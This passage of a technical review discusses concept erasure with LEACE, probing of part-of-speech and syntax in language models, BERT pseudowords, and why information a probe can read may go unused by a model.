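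*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) shifts tense and aspect while a model generates text, and finds tense easier to change than aspect. It counts an output as degenerate if it lacks a verb or keeps repeating itself. A test on "walk" would need a similar check, since "home" could become more likely in text that no longer makes sense.

### What removal damages and what it leaves

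An edit that removes a part-of-speech distinction also removes any other information that correlates with the labels. If verbs tend to come early in the sentence, for example, removing the noun-verb difference also removes some information about position. One safeguard is to test the edited model on a task that doesn't need the category. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) removes syntactic information from translation models with LEACE, then tests the edited vectors on word-for-word translation of content words, where accuracy falls only slightly.

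Removal can also leave much of the information in place. LEACE blocks linear probes, but a model's layers are not linear and may still use what remains. In one comparison in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), classifiers recovered a two-way attribute with 88.0 per cent accuracy before LEACE and 84.5 per cent after it. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that all its stronger, quadratic erasure methods backfired, and considers LEACE more reliable.

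The guarantee also covers only the data as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-way label and doesn't equalise the averages within subgroups. If the subgroups are words, the noun and verb uses of "walk" can remain far apart even when the noun and verb averages over all words are equal. This fits the high accuracy that Houghton and colleagues found after removing the shared direction. An edit also may not carry over to new cases. In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026), LEACE removed language identity for the twelve languages used to fit it, but a classifier still recognised six other languages almost perfectly.

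Later layers may also restore what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with no input words masked, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. If removing the noun-verb difference at "walk" doesn't change the model's output, later layers may have recovered the difference from the neighbouring words.

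A plot can confirm that an edit changed the vectors. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) shows German and French court summaries as two groups on the first PCA axis before the LEACE edit, and as one overlapping group after it. The merged plot gives no evidence about whether a model needed the difference between the two groups.

### The empty space between groups

LEACE moves the noun and verb averages to the same point, which may lie in the gap between the two groups. How we interpret these tests, or a plot, therefore depends partly on what a model does with vectors from such a gap.

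Karidi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth*, explored regions of this kind through BERT's own predictions. They worked with senses of verbs and prepositions, not with parts of speech. For an ambiguous word such as "on" in "The dinner is on Monday", they took its contextual vector $x_t$ and searched for an input embedding that would reproduce it:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z} \lVert \text{BERT}(z) - x_t \rVert^2$$

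They call $z^{*}$ a pseudoword. They replaced "on" with it, masked "Monday", and had BERT predict the masked word. With the ordinary embedding of "on", the top five predictions were "fire", "offer", "sale", "Friday" and "hold". With the pseudoword, all five were days of the week. Across 94 test cases, the top prediction fitted the original sense 78 per cent of the time with pseudowords and 40 per cent with ordinary embeddings.

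They then moved pseudowords, for example along the line from "in" as a place to "in" as a time. Nearby points usually kept the same sense, but between the regions for different senses they found "sense voids", where the predictions matched no intelligible sense. They write in the abstract that this happens occasionally and in the introduction that it happens often, so it is unclear how common the voids are.

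By analogy, the space between the noun and verb uses in a plot of "walk" may not be a gradual scale from one to the other. A vector from the middle could produce predictions that suit neither a noun nor a verb. Some of the harm from removal may then come from pushing vectors into regions where ordinary text never puts them. The space could also be empty only because the sample is small.

A researcher can convert a blank spot on a PCA plot back into a vector and run it through the model's remaining layers to see how the model handles it. Each spot corresponds to many possible vectors, but the researcher can select one by setting the discarded components to their averages. Ordinary t-SNE provides no way to convert a spot on the plot back into a vector.

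### Readable but unused

Three recent studies compare what probes can read with what models do. All three concern grammar other than part of speech.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained probes on 32 models to recover which words in a sentence depend on which, and compared the probes' accuracy with the models' scores on BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Across all of BLiMP, none of the three kinds of syntax probe significantly predicted the scores. Two kinds predicted scores for one phenomenon, the agreement of words such as "herself", but a control probe trained on word similarity could also predict scores on a grammatical task. Because these comparisons are between models, they don't show that any particular model doesn't use the structure its probe recovers.

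*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compares models' answers with probe results on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. On questions about sentences of the second kind, a small Qwen3 model chose correctly 25 per cent of the time, while a probe reached 90 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model was favouring the nearer noun even though its vectors distinguished the two cases. Qwen3-14B still scored only 58 per cent on a paraphrase version, against 100 per cent for the probe, but one Gemma model showed hardly any gap. The benchmark has just 48 items, and the probe scores are inflated because they are the best over many layers and combinations of positions.

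He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, show how such a gap can arise. A model scores each possible next token $v$ by the dot product of its final vector $h$ with an output vector $w_v$. After "The keys to the cabinet", the choice between "are" and "is" depends on

$$h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

If the vectors for singular and plural subjects differ only at right angles to $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$, a probe can identify the number perfectly even though that difference has no effect on the model's choice between "is" and "are". In Pythia-6.9B, a probe for the subject's number was close to its maximum accuracy by step 512, about 0.4 per cent of the way through training, when the model's choices were still at chance. Applying output vectors from other intermediate stages of training to the same states gave no better results. The gap is largest early in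 training, and on several tasks the model's choices later become as accurate as the probe, so the early gap is weak evidence about finished models.

The same calculation works for "walk" in the last layer of a left-to-right model. Ignoring the final normalisation, a shift of length $s$ along the category direction $d$ changes the score of "home" relative to "was" by $s\,d \cdot (w_{\text{home}} - w_{\text{was}})$. If $d \cdot (w_{\text{home}} - w_{\text{was}})$ is close to zero, even a wide gap between nouns and verbs along $d$ has little effect on the choice between those two words.
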